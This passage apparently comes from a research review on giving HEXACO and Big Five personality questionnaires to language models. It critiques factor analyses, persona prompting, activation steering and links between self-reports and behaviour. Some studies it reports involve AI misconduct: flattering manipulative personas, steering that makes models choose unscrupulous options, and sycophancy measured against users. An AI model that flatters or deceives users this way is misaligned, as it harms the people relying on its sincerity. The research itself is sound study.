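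The researchers then derived the factors from the answers instead of specifying them in advance. The people's answers produced seven factors, most of them recognizable as HEXACO dimensions. GPT-4's answers also produced seven and GPT-3.5's produced five, but most of these made little sense. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their subject. GPT-4 did have two small factors made up of related items from Honesty-Humility and Emotionality.

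If the models leaned toward one end of the response scale, the reversed items would vary together, but the forward-keyed items should also load on the factor, with the opposite sign. Most did not, so the lean can't be the whole explanation. Many reversed items are admissions of faults, so the models may have been more willing to admit faults in some runs than in others.

The dark-traits questionnaire allowed another check, since high scores on Honesty-Humility should go with low scores on dark traits. They did, and the table gives the correlation for each trait.

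| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −.57 | +.41 | −.24 | −.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −.50 | +.41 | −.22 | −.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −.33 | +.40 | −.22 | No variation |
| Entitlement rage | −.37 | +.41 | −.23 | −.11 |

When GPT-3.5's answers scored higher for honesty and modesty, they also tended to score higher for cruelty and entitlement. Its average scores for cruelty and rage were above the human averages. But the correlations suggest that the scores didn't mean what they mean in people, and that the high averages alone were therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was dangerous.

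GPT-4's correlations have the expected sign, but temperature could have produced them. The researchers picked a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. Higher temperatures make unlikely answers more common, which would lower GPT-4's very high honesty scores and raise its very low dark-trait scores. These scores would then correlate negatively even if no trait had changed. The researchers repeated the factor analysis at ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure, so the varying temperature doesn't explain why the original analysis found none.

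*Cognitive phantoms* shows that the variation between runs isn't variation in the six HEXACO traits, so researchers can't use that variation to validate the questionnaire. The paper also suggests that the traits may not exist in these models, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a trait that stayed constant from run to run would produce no pattern in the variation. Psychologists would have the same difficulty if they gave the form to one person 400 times. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but argue that even if the traits were constant, honesty and dark traits should correlate as theory predicts. That seems wrong, since two constants don't correlate.

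All three are OpenAI models from 2023 or early 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on newer models.

### A favorable result from repeated runs

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, came to a much more positive conclusion about repeated runs, although they weren't studying personality. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, running each model 500 times. It measured whether respondents found the recommendations useful and easy to use, and whether they intended to keep buying from Amazon. They compared the results with answers from 248 recent Amazon customers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online work platform.

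The items grouped as intended in every model's answers except LLaMA-2's. In GPT-4o's answers, the items loaded .86 to .94 on their own factors, while the factors correlated only .53 to .62 with each other. GPT-4o's answers therefore distinguished usefulness from ease of use and did not just repeat one number.

However, the procedure made consistent answers likely. The models' answers hardly varied on their own, so the researchers began each run with a random question and a random answer to it. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all the earlier answers in its prompt. If the random answer was "strongly disagree" to an item saying that recommendations were easy to understand, a model that stayed consistent with it would also disagree that they were easy to learn. All 13 items were positively worded, so the test also couldn't distinguish responses to the items'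 content from a tendency to choose one end of the scale.

Li and colleagues also report that the same factors predicted buying in the models and in people, because usefulness and ease of use had positive effects in both. But ease of use had a much larger effect than usefulness in people (.65 against .22), while usefulness had the larger effect in all four models (.46 against .30 in GPT-4o).

### Characters in place of people

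A model's answers vary much more when it is given different characters to play. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton used this approach to recreate Ashton's study of 1,710 adjectives. They had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales, and then rate every adjective as each character.

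The six-factor solution had three clear factors (dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness) but no good equivalent of Emotionality or Conscientiousness. The researchers preferred a ten-factor solution because it had the highest average alpha, .73. It included a Conscientiousness factor but split Emotionality into three, and it added two factors they named "Unheroic" and "Unartistic".

The alphas may be misleading because adjectives at opposite ends of a factor may not have been reverse-scored. In the six-factor solution, three alphas were negative (−.20, −.47 and −.42), which is very unusual for items that a factor analysis has grouped together. The five-factor solution shows the pattern that this mistake would produce. Its dishonesty factor, whose leading adjectives all point the same way, had an alpha of .94, while its assertiveness factor, which contrasts "placid" and "mild" with "forceful"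 and "outspoken", had an alpha of −.56. If the adjectives were not reverse-scored, the case for ten factors over six is weak.

A second set of characters gave a different structure. Most of them had professional jobs, and GPT-4 had given them mild faults such as "bad time management". The best solution had eight factors, none of which was Honesty-Humility. The researchers think the milder faults were the reason, since a factor for dishonesty can't appear unless some of the characters are dishonest. The model was the same both times, so the factors depended heavily on which characters were used.

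GPT-4 also filled in the 100-item HEXACO form as each character. The questionnaire scores agreed well with the scores on the matching adjective factors, with correlations (ignoring sign) of .93 for Conscientiousness and .81 for Honesty-Humility, though only .45 for Openness. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled in the form for the same characters, its scores had an average correlation of .75 with GPT-4's adjective ratings, compared with .77 for GPT-4's own questionnaire scores. The two models may have agreed this well because they were playing the same characters.

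In a sense, these characters come close to meeting Borsboom's conditions, because the biographies exist and differences between them cause differences in the answers. But the questionnaire then measures the biographies rather than GPT-4.

### Six sets of generated answers

*Not Yet*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, made a larger comparison using the 100-item form. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 each answered it as about 300 characters of two kinds. "Persona" characters were described in five everyday sentences, such as ones about wearing leather and listening to metal. "Shape" characters were described by five adjectives at a set strength, such as "extremely friendly, extremely energetic". The paper compared the six sets of answers, one for each model and kind of character, with those of 7,204 people.

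| | People | Persona characters | Shape characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of the six-factor model | .76 | .60–.66 | .58–.66 |
| Alpha for the six dimensions | .81–.87 | .59–.92 | .81–.96 |
| Average correlation between dimensions, ignoring sign | .16 | .19–.26 | .37–.42 |

(GPT-4's persona answers have no fit value because the analysis didn't reach a solution.)

The fit for the human answers was well below the usual .90, so a low value can't by itself disqualify a model, but every set of generated answers that could be analyzed fitted worse than the human answers. The facets mostly belonged to the right dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured this with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. They found values of at least .96 for every dimension except Emotionality, where the values fell as low as .72.

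The correlations between dimensions were less similar to those in people. Honesty-Humility and Emotionality had a slight negative correlation in people (−.12) but a positive one in all six sets of generated answers (.05 to .30). With the shape characters, the dimensions were also less distinct. In LLaMA 3, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness correlated at .77, compared with .32 in people. A description of somebody only as extremely friendly doesn't indicate whether they are also honest, and the model's answers seem to follow a pattern in which good qualities go together.

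High alphas did not indicate this problem. The shape characters often had higher alphas than the people, because the model portrayed each trait more uniformly than real people express it. Average scores barely indicated the problem either, since most sets were within about 0.35 points of the human averages for the six dimensions.

### The positive case for characters

The shape method comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, a 2025 Cambridge and Google DeepMind study of 18 models by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues. The study makes a more favorable case. Wang and colleagues report that the study's simulated profiles from Google's PaLM resembled human test results. According to Mercer and colleagues, an early version used two Big Five tests and found that fine-tuning, or further training, made the personality structure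 more stable.

Peereboom and colleagues object that Serapio-García and colleagues tested validity by checking whether scale scores correlated as theory predicts, without examining the underlying structure. GPT-4 would have partly passed such a test in Peereboom and colleagues' own experiment, since its honesty scores correlated negatively with dark traits. The objection is fair, but the two studies used different populations. Serapio-García and colleagues' results can support the claim that a capable model portrays a requested personality consistently, even if the variation between its unprompted runs has no structure.

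Training can bring the factor structure of a model's answers much closer to the human one. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they described a Big Five profile in the prompt, congruence with the human factors was .46 to .63, depending on the questionnaire and wording. They then trained add-on components on the answers and trait scores of 15,775 people, and congruence on items outside the training set rose to between .79 and .86. Congruence between two random halves of the human sample was about .98.

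The trained system also reproduced known links with other questionnaires, such as the one between Conscientiousness and grit. On average, its pattern of correlations matched the published ones at .87. But a simple rule that treated Neuroticism as bad and the other four traits as good scored .82 without using a model. Much of the system's apparent psychological insight could therefore be a general sense of which qualities are desirable.

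### Differences between models

Comparing many models most resembles the usual human study, and it is the relevant comparison for judging whether one model is more honest than another. It is hard to find enough models, though. Fifty is a large sample for AI research, but too few for a dependable factor analysis of 100 items.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided this problem by reducing each questionnaire to one summary score. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4. The questionnaires covered subjects from anxiety to conspiracy beliefs and included the 100-item HEXACO form. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in these scores. The HEXACO summary score correlated with that component at .93 in absolute value.

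The researchers call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because models at one end more readily claimed human experiences. Items that human raters judged to be about inner life tended to fall toward that end, and socially desirable items toward the other. These and four other rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component, so the interpretation is incomplete. Models from the same company could score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score among the 50 models was 8.05.

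This doesn't directly test the six dimensions, because a single summary of all 100 items can't show whether they form six groups. But it does make it risky to take HEXACO scores at face value. Two models might differ in Emotionality because one is willing to write as if it had feelings and the other isn't.

Models may differ in consistent ways that a human questionnaire isn't designed to find. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used 240 items written for language models and found five factors, including one for verbosity. When the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs to remove most of the random variation, they got almost the same factors, with congruence of at least .99. The factors changed more when they left out whole companies. Without OpenAI's four models, congruence for verbosity, the worst-matching factor, fell to .61.

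### Structure without a respondent

Even six perfect factors wouldn't settle what the scores measure, because much of the structure is already in the wording of the items. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) reviews studies that analyze the items without collecting any answers. A language model converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researcher runs a factor analysis on the similarities between the lists. Guenole and colleagues did this with a free 240-item version of HEXACO and largely recovered its six dimensions, though the loadings often differed noticeably from those in people's answers.

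A model that gave similar answers to statements with similar meanings could therefore produce something like the HEXACO structure without having traits of its own. Its answers would only need to vary for some reason, such as a different character in each prompt. Human answers partly reflect the wording too, but people's scores also predict whether they will lie about a die roll, which similarity between the statements can't explain.

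Lin's main point about favorable statistics is that they describe a pattern in the answers but don't show what in the model, if anything, the score refers to. In people, worrying about the future involves having a future and something to lose in it, but a model can agree that it worries without having either.

Under Lin's "dual-validity" framework, researchers need evidence that a score means what they say it means and that their experiment supports their claims about cause and effect. How much evidence they need depends on the claim. Using a model to sort survey comments requires little more than checking its accuracy. Calling a model anxious requires evidence that the concept applies to it, and claiming that the model helps explain human anxiety requires evidence that similar processes occur in models and people.

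Lin thinks researchers should look for "computational analogs" of human traits. For Conscientiousness, this might be how well a model sticks to a goal and keeps its work organized, without assuming that it has self-discipline. Such an analog could meet Borsboom's first condition, since a trait is a lasting tendency, which doesn't by definition require a human mind. Testing the second condition would still require an experiment, such as giving the questionnaire to a copy of the model trained to deceive.

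### Comparing a person's score with a model's

Comparing people with models requires a further condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose that each answer follows the equation

answer = *a* + *b* × trait + noise

Here *b* is the item's loading, and *a* is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the trait. If *b* is the same in two groups, a one-point difference in the trait has the same effect on the answers in both. Comparing the groups' averages also requires *a* to be the same.

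The Honesty-Humility items about money and luxury show how this can fail. Suppose a chatbot scores one point higher on both items, after recoding, because it has no use for possessions. Its average over the ten items rises by 0.2 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation among visitors to the HEXACO website, although it is no more honest.

*Position* (2025) argues that nobody should treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's without first testing for invariance. Peereboom and colleagues would have preferred to run such a test, but it requires the six-factor structure to fit each group separately, and that structure didn't fit either GPT model's answers.

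Researchers can still compare models' answers directly with people's. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this with newer models, including GPT-5.4, and a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. It uses human scores as a benchmark, and explicitly not as evidence that models and people are psychologically equivalent. The models' scores overlapped most with people's on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models' scores were generally higher than people's and closer together, and the gaps were largest on conscientiousness and emotional stability.

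## Asking a model to play a HEXACO character or to rate another person

Researchers use the HEXACO items to have a language model describe itself, answer as a character, or rate someone else. A chatbot might strongly agree that it wouldn't use flattery to get a raise, strongly disagree while playing a con artist, and choose "neutral" for a job candidate it knows nothing about. These answers don't contradict each other, because each describes a different target.

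When a model plays a character or rates another person, researchers have something to compare its answers with. A researcher who writes a character knows what that character is like, and researchers can compare ratings of other people with data from real people. They have no similar standard for a model's answers about itself, because nobody knows what its true Honesty-Humility score should be.

### Writing a dimension into a prompt

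A persona prompt often starts from Lee and Ashton's own descriptions of high and low scorers, rewritten in the second person. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, the prompt for low Honesty-Humility describes someone who "flatters others to get what you want" and covers the other three facets similarly. The researchers wrote 12 such prompts, a high and a low version for each of the six dimensions, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

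Each character then completed the 100-item form to check that the prompt had worked. Characters prompted to be high on a dimension scored between 4.38 and 5.00 on it, and those prompted to be low scored between 1.00 and 1.69.

This check is partly circular. The prompt tells the model that it flatters people to get what it wants, and the questionnaire then asks whether it would use flattery to get what it wants. A model can score 1.00 by matching the two sentences, which takes some understanding of language but isn't evidence that the model would flatter anyone in a conversation while playing the character.

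The check is worth running because it can still fail. *The Illusion of Debiasing* used similar prompts with a smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the high-Conscientiousness prompt raised its Conscientiousness score by only 0.008 human standard deviations.

A less circular test looks at the dimensions the prompt doesn't mention. *The Illusion of Debiasing* measured how far the other five scores moved for each standard deviation of change in the requested one, and compared the pattern with how traits are related in people. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, prompts for a low level of a trait scored about .55 in all three models. Prompts for a high level scored −.29 for GPT-4o-mini, −.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about zero for LLaMA. The models could raise the requested trait, but their other scores didn't change as they would in a typical person with more of that trait.

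### Bias and toxicity in character

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* went on to test what the characters did. One test used 29,246 multiple-choice questions that mention two people from different social groups and don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might ask which of two applicants, one old and one young, was bad with computers. The right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

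(share of wrong answers) × (2 × stereotyped share of the wrong answers − 1)

The score is a percentage that runs from −100, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 100, when every answer follows it. The table gives the average over 11 categories, such as age and religion.

| Character | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.50 | −0.07 |
| High Honesty-Humility | 0.72 | 1.50 | −0.17 |
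| Low Honesty-Humility | 2.49 | 2.72 | −0.39 |
| High Agreeableness | 0.54 | 1.54 | −0.36 |
| Low Agreeableness | 3.39 | 6.41 | 1.85 |

The paper recommends high Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility as an easy way to reduce bias, but its results better support avoiding low Agreeableness. The high and low Agreeableness characters differ by 3.31 points on average, and 2.89 of those points come from the low Agreeableness characters doing worse than the model with no character. Low Agreeableness differed significantly from the default in all three models, high Agreeableness in none, and high Honesty-Humility only in GPT-4o-mini. With 36 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

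The effects on writing were much larger. When the models continued 1,199 sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic text, high Agreeableness more than halved the toxicity score in every model (from 26.1 to 10.6 out of 100 in Qwen, for example). Low Agreeableness raised it to between 31.8 and 36.7.

Low Honesty-Humility unexpectedly made the writing more positive. On a second set of 3,014 more neutral openings, the share of continuations that software classified as positive rose by an average of 61 percentage points, to between 86% and 94%, because the manipulative characters flattered everyone. Human annotators who read a sample also found these characters' writing more positive than the default, so the software wasn't simply misreading it. A developer who chose a persona for its pleasant tone could therefore end up with the least sincere one.

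If a character writes more warmly about every group, average sentiment improves, but the treatment is still unfair if one group gets a colder tone than the others. *The Illusion of Debiasing* therefore measured the gap in sentiment between groups. Of 144 combinations of model, persona and subject area, only a small minority showed a change that was clearly different from zero, and some of those changes went in opposite directions. In GPT-4o-mini, high Agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, while high Openness widened the gap between religions by 0.09.

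The researchers also asked the models to pair names of social groups with positive or negative words. Without a persona, the three models scored between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype. Most personas didn't change the score.

The two papers' results differ more on the multiple-choice questions. *The Illusion of Debiasing* gives GPT-4o-mini a default bias score of 70.0 for physical appearance, while *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* gives the same model 0.76 on the same benchmark with the same formula. The newer paper's quoted scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests it used about 30 questions per category. A small random sample wouldn't turn 0.76 into 70, so the prompts or the choice of questions must have differed too. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the sentiment results are the stronger part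 of the newer paper's case.

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reused the 12 HEXACO prompts and added others for the dark traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Six models played Indian workers and wrote 23,400 short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan. The characters with dark traits produced more gender-stereotyped writing than those with socially desirable HEXACO traits.

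However, the method makes it hard to separate gender from personality. A text counted as male-stereotyped if its meaning was closer to words such as "assertive" and "ambitious" than to words such as "empathetic" and "nurturing". A model prompted to write as a narcissist of either sex will tend to produce text closer to the first group. The check on the prompts was also weak, because Kumar and colleagues gave a dark-traits questionnaire to GPT 5.2, which wasn't one of the six models and whose answers couldn't show whether the HEXACO prompts had worked.

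### Moral dilemmas

*Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make different moral choices when playing different HEXACO characters. The prompts, written in Chinese, listed a few adjectives for each dimension. The high Honesty-Humility character was honest, fair, sincere, modest and not greedy, and the low one lacked those traits. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 then responded to moral dilemmas in which the utilitarian choice, the one with the better overall outcome, was typically to sacrifice one person to save several.

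The table gives the share of utilitarian choices. The "People" column compares human participants who were high or low in each trait.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Honesty-Humility | 45% | 27% | 13% | 45% |
| Low Honesty-Humility | 51% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| High Agreeableness | 54% | 30% | 15% | 53% |
| Low Agreeableness | 44% | 98% | 74% | 95% |
| High Conscientiousness | 55% | 47% | 19% | 67% |
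| Low Conscientiousness | 50% | 68% | 28% | 83% |

In all three models, characters high in these traits made fewer utilitarian choices than characters low in them. (Whether that makes them more moral is a separate question, since many philosophers defend the utilitarian choice.)

Honesty-Humility made a difference in the same direction in the models as in people, but the difference was between 55 and 84 percentage points in the models and only six in people. The prompts probably explain much of this, because the low character has no honesty at all, while a person with a low score is only a little less honest than average.

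Extreme prompts can't explain the results for the other two traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, because the models reversed the direction of the effect. Agreeable and conscientious people made slightly more utilitarian choices than their opposites, but agreeable and conscientious characters played by the models made fewer. The models seem to have associated all three traits with being a good person, and being a good person with refusing to sacrifice anyone.

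ERNIE's results also show that the questionnaire check can mislead. Its high and low Honesty-Humility characters scored 4.21 and 3.68, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, so a researcher relying on the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompt had failed. Yet the low character made the utilitarian choice every time and the high one less than half the time. When Li and colleagues had ERNIE write stories in character, the high character's stories scored 4.13 for Honesty-Humility and the low character's 1.67, although the test statistics imply only three scores per condition.

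All three models are several years old. Newer ones may have a better idea of how agreeable people respond to dilemmas.

### Changing a model's choices without describing a character

Liu and colleagues' method changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of telling the model what it is like. For each of their 20 behavioral patterns, they wrote pairs of opposite behaviors, with a reason for each behavior. For fairness, one behavior might be keeping money that belongs to someone else and the other returning it. They recorded the activations as the model processed the reasons for each side, and took the average difference between the two sets as a direction. They could then add this direction to the activations while the model answered new questions.

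Across all 20 patterns, the seven open-weight models normally chose the riskier or less scrupulous option 21.3% of the time. Pushing the activations one way raised this to 82.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 9.6%. Liu and colleagues extracted the directions from scenarios about what the model itself would do, but the same directions also changed the advice it gave and how it carried out tasks. The difference between the two pushes was 79.6 percentage points in the original scenarios and 67.4 in tasks.

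The result is less circular than a questionnaire check, because the test used new situations and both options were meant to look reasonable. Some overlap remains, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both sets of scenarios from the same specifications. Each option also came with a sentence about why it was appealing, so part of the effect could be a preference for familiar-sounding reasons.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model can make the intended choice for an unintended reason. When they extracted the direction from final answers instead of reasons, steering for low sincerity tended to produce general warmth or a wish for approval instead of the calculated flattery they wanted. These would be hard to distinguish with a questionnaire, or with the sentiment software that rated manipulative characters so highly.

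### Rating a candidate known only by sex

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* used the observer-report form, which changes "I" to "he" or "she". Each model played a hiring manager who had decided to hire Candidate A, described as male or female. It then had to rate the candidate on all 100 items without a résumé or interview.

Six models did this in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, 400 times for each sex, for a total of 1.92 million ratings. The table gives Cohen's *d* for Emotionality, with positive values where the model rated women higher. The first row compares women's and men's self-ratings in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

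| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Korean, the gap between Claude's Emotionality ratings of the female and male candidates was 2.04, five times the sex difference among Koreans. Claude rated the female candidate higher on all 16 Emotionality items, and the gap was largest on the item about feeling like crying when others cry.

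The researchers describe this as a comparison of magnitudes and not of the same construct, because the raters, the targets and the process all differ. The model rates an anonymous candidate, while people rate themselves. A Korean woman answering the item about crying can judge her own emotions by recalling times when she cried or didn't, whereas Claude has only the word "female" and answers from what it associates with women.

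Even the magnitudes are hard to compare, because *d* divides the gap by the standard deviation, and Claude's standard deviation, like GPT-3's, comes from repeated runs. In Korean it was only 0.20 points. Claude rated women 3.22 and men 2.81 on average, a gap of 0.41 points on the five-point scale. If Koreans' scores spread about as widely as those of visitors to the HEXACO website, Koreans' self-reported difference of *d* = 0.41 is about a quarter of a point, and Claude's gap is roughly 1.6 times as large.

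The same calculation for English, where Claude's *d* was 1.49 and its standard deviation 0.28, also gives a gap of 0.41 points. The gap between the sexes was therefore the same in both languages, and Claude's *d* was larger in Korean only because its scores varied less from run to run.

The paper describes a "cross-lingual amplification" of stereotypes in the three American models, but their average *d* was highest in English, at 1.35, and between 1.20 and 1.29 in the other languages. The ratio of the models' *d* to the human figure rises mainly because the human differences are smaller in East Asia. This could still be a problem for a Korean employer, who would get stereotypes closer to American self-reports than to Korean ones.

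The researchers also argue that telling the models about the hiring decision should have weakened the stereotype, as information about competence often does in people. But every prompt mentioned the decision, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning it had any effect.

A match with the human figure can be misleading too. Syn-Pro, built for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese difference for Emotionality overall because two errors offset each other: it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63, against 0.39 in the human data) and missed the one in anxiety (−0.04 against 0.14).

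### Knowing a trait and having it

These experiments are good evidence that models have learned what the HEXACO dimensions mean. The models can turn a short description into consistent answers, and they can express a trait in stories and choices as well as on a questionnaire. The American models also showed the largest sex difference on Emotionality, as people do. Across all six models, no sex difference on the other five dimensions exceeded 0.51.

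Models are less reliable at reproducing how people with those traits behave. Their answers to the dilemmas reversed the human pattern for two dimensions, and prompts for high trait levels also moved untargeted traits in the wrong directions. Studies that use characters in place of human participants, such as the one with 310 GPT-4 biographies, depend on this ability.

A model can do all of this without having the traits. Claude can associate emotion with women without being emotional. A model whose scores go from about 5 to about 1 when the prompt changes isn't both extremely honest and extremely dishonest. But playing roles doesn't show that a model lacks traits either, since an honest actor can play a swindler. We judge the actor's honesty by how they behave offstage.

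It is hard to tell when a model is not playing a character. Without a persona, GPT-4 scored 4.51 on Honesty-Humility in Li and colleagues' experiment, close to the honest character's 4.83 and far from the dishonest character's 2.01. GPT-4 may have a lasting tendency toward honesty, or its training may have taught it to play an honest assistant by default. In the second case, a different instruction could replace that character as easily as any other.

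The character in the prompt may matter more to a user than the model's default character. If a company tells its chatbot to play a salesperson who flatters customers, the chatbot will probably flatter them, even if the same model scores 4.5 on Honesty-Humility without that instruction.

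## Whether scores predict what a model does

A model's self-description could come entirely from a role it learned in training and still be useful, as long as the model kept to that role in its work. Researchers test this by comparing the model's scores with its behavior outside the questionnaire. Psychologists call the outside measure a criterion, and a test has criterion validity if its scores predict the criterion. A scale called "Honesty-Humility" needs this kind of evidence to justify its name, because if high scorers cheated as often as low scorers, the scale would only measure how respondents fill in forms.

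### What counts as good prediction

Personality scores predict single acts only weakly even in people, so it would be unfair to expect a model's score to do much better. In the die-roll and coin-toss studies, people low in Honesty-Humility were much more often willing to lie than people high in it. The experimenters couldn't see who lied, but the estimated rates imply a correlation of about −.27 between the score and lying. The score therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in lying, which is still enough to be useful when comparing groups.

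An unreliable measure of behavior also limits how strongly questionnaire scores can correlate with it. If the measure has a reliability of .31, even a perfect questionnaire can only be expected to correlate with it at √.31, or .56. A low correlation may therefore mean that the questionnaire is poor, that the measure of behavior is poor, or both.

### Self-reports and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

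- **Risk-taking:** deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** pairing names associated with different social groups with good or bad words.
- **Honesty:** answering factual questions, stating a confidence level, and then stating it again on review.
- **Sycophancy:** answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user gives the opposite opinion.

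The honesty task produced two measures, one comparing confidence with accuracy and the other comparing the two confidence levels. The researchers used human studies to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a behavior. For example, they predicted that more agreeable respondents would give in to the user more often.

About 24% of the links between self-reports and behavior were statistically significant, but only 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, where chance would give 50%. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the direction seen in humans 43–50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%, and only the last was clearly better than chance. With 12 models, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would do that well by luck. But the higher figures all came from large models, so self-reports may be more informative in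 larger models. The study didn't include any models that reason before answering.

Much of the analysis looked at variation within a single model. The researchers ran each model 27 times with different prompts, temperatures and repetitions, and tested whether its scores and behavior varied together. This test can't detect the effect of a trait that stays constant from run to run. The researchers found few consistent links, both within single models and when they pooled the models to include differences between them.

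The honesty task is also a poor criterion for HEXACO Honesty-Humility. It measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a person can be good or bad at judging their own accuracy whether or not they are sincere.

*The Personality Illusion* reports that telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their Agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. In other experiments, however, personas changed models' choices a great deal.

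### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used material closer to everyday chatbot use than card games and word pairings. It took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns and Reddit, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on values. A reply counted as expressing a trait if people high in that trait tended to identify with the reply.

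The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was under each of eight open-weight models. A model's score for a trait was the average log-probability of the replies expressing that trait, with every question counting equally. They ranked the traits within each model by score and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Big Five | Values |
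|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | .77 | .74 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | .26 | .31 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .11 | .28 |

Scores from the questionnaires matched each other much more closely than they matched the replies. For individual models, the correlation between the long Big Five questionnaire and the replies ranged from −.50 to .90. These figures mean little, because random rankings of five traits would produce correlations with a standard deviation of .50. Averaging over eight models reduces that standard deviation to about .18, so the average correlation of .26 is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

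Song and colleagues also checked that the comparison works in people, which makes the study unusually fair in that respect. They used four-fifths of the participants to work out which replies went with which traits, and tested the result on the rest. The remaining participants identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire scores, a relationship that seems to be weaker or missing in models.

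But the probability of a reply also depends on its wording and length. A model might give the same advice as one of the five replies in a different style, so that exact text would be improbable. To check this, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own and ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable prepared reply had an average rank of 5.7, compared with about 2.7 expected if the prepared replies had been as natural for the model as its own. The prepared replies were therefore plausible but not typical of what the models write. Adjusting for length didn't remove the gap between the two kinds of comparison.

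The study also differs from most uses of HEXACO in that it compares traits within a single model, such as whether the model is more open than conscientious. Safety researchers usually want to know whether one model is more honest than another.

When Song and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items to make the intended trait less obvious, models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. The models had evidently been consistent partly because they recognized what each item was about.

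### HEXACO and choices between actions

A situational judgment test, which employers use to select staff, describes a situation and asks the respondent to choose what to do. The police scenes in *Measure what Matters* form such a test, with one response for each HEXACO dimension. Experts wrote 20 scenes and GPT-4.1 produced variations on them. Several models, mainly the small Gemma-3-4B, then chose responses while playing police officers of eight types, such as the "Problem Solver" and the "Avoider".

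The characters' HEXACO questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at .25 to .35. The paper describes this as typical evidence that two tests measure the same thing, but the scores and choices share only 6–12% of their variation. That is low for two tests of the same trait taken by the same characters.

The choices predicted results on other tests better than the questionnaire did. For example, Agreeableness measured from choices correlated at .70 with EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with .51 for the questionnaire. But characters whose choices scored higher on a group of traits that included Honesty-Humility tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA mostly measures what the respondent knows, and a sincere person can believe a myth, so it is a poor test of sincerity.

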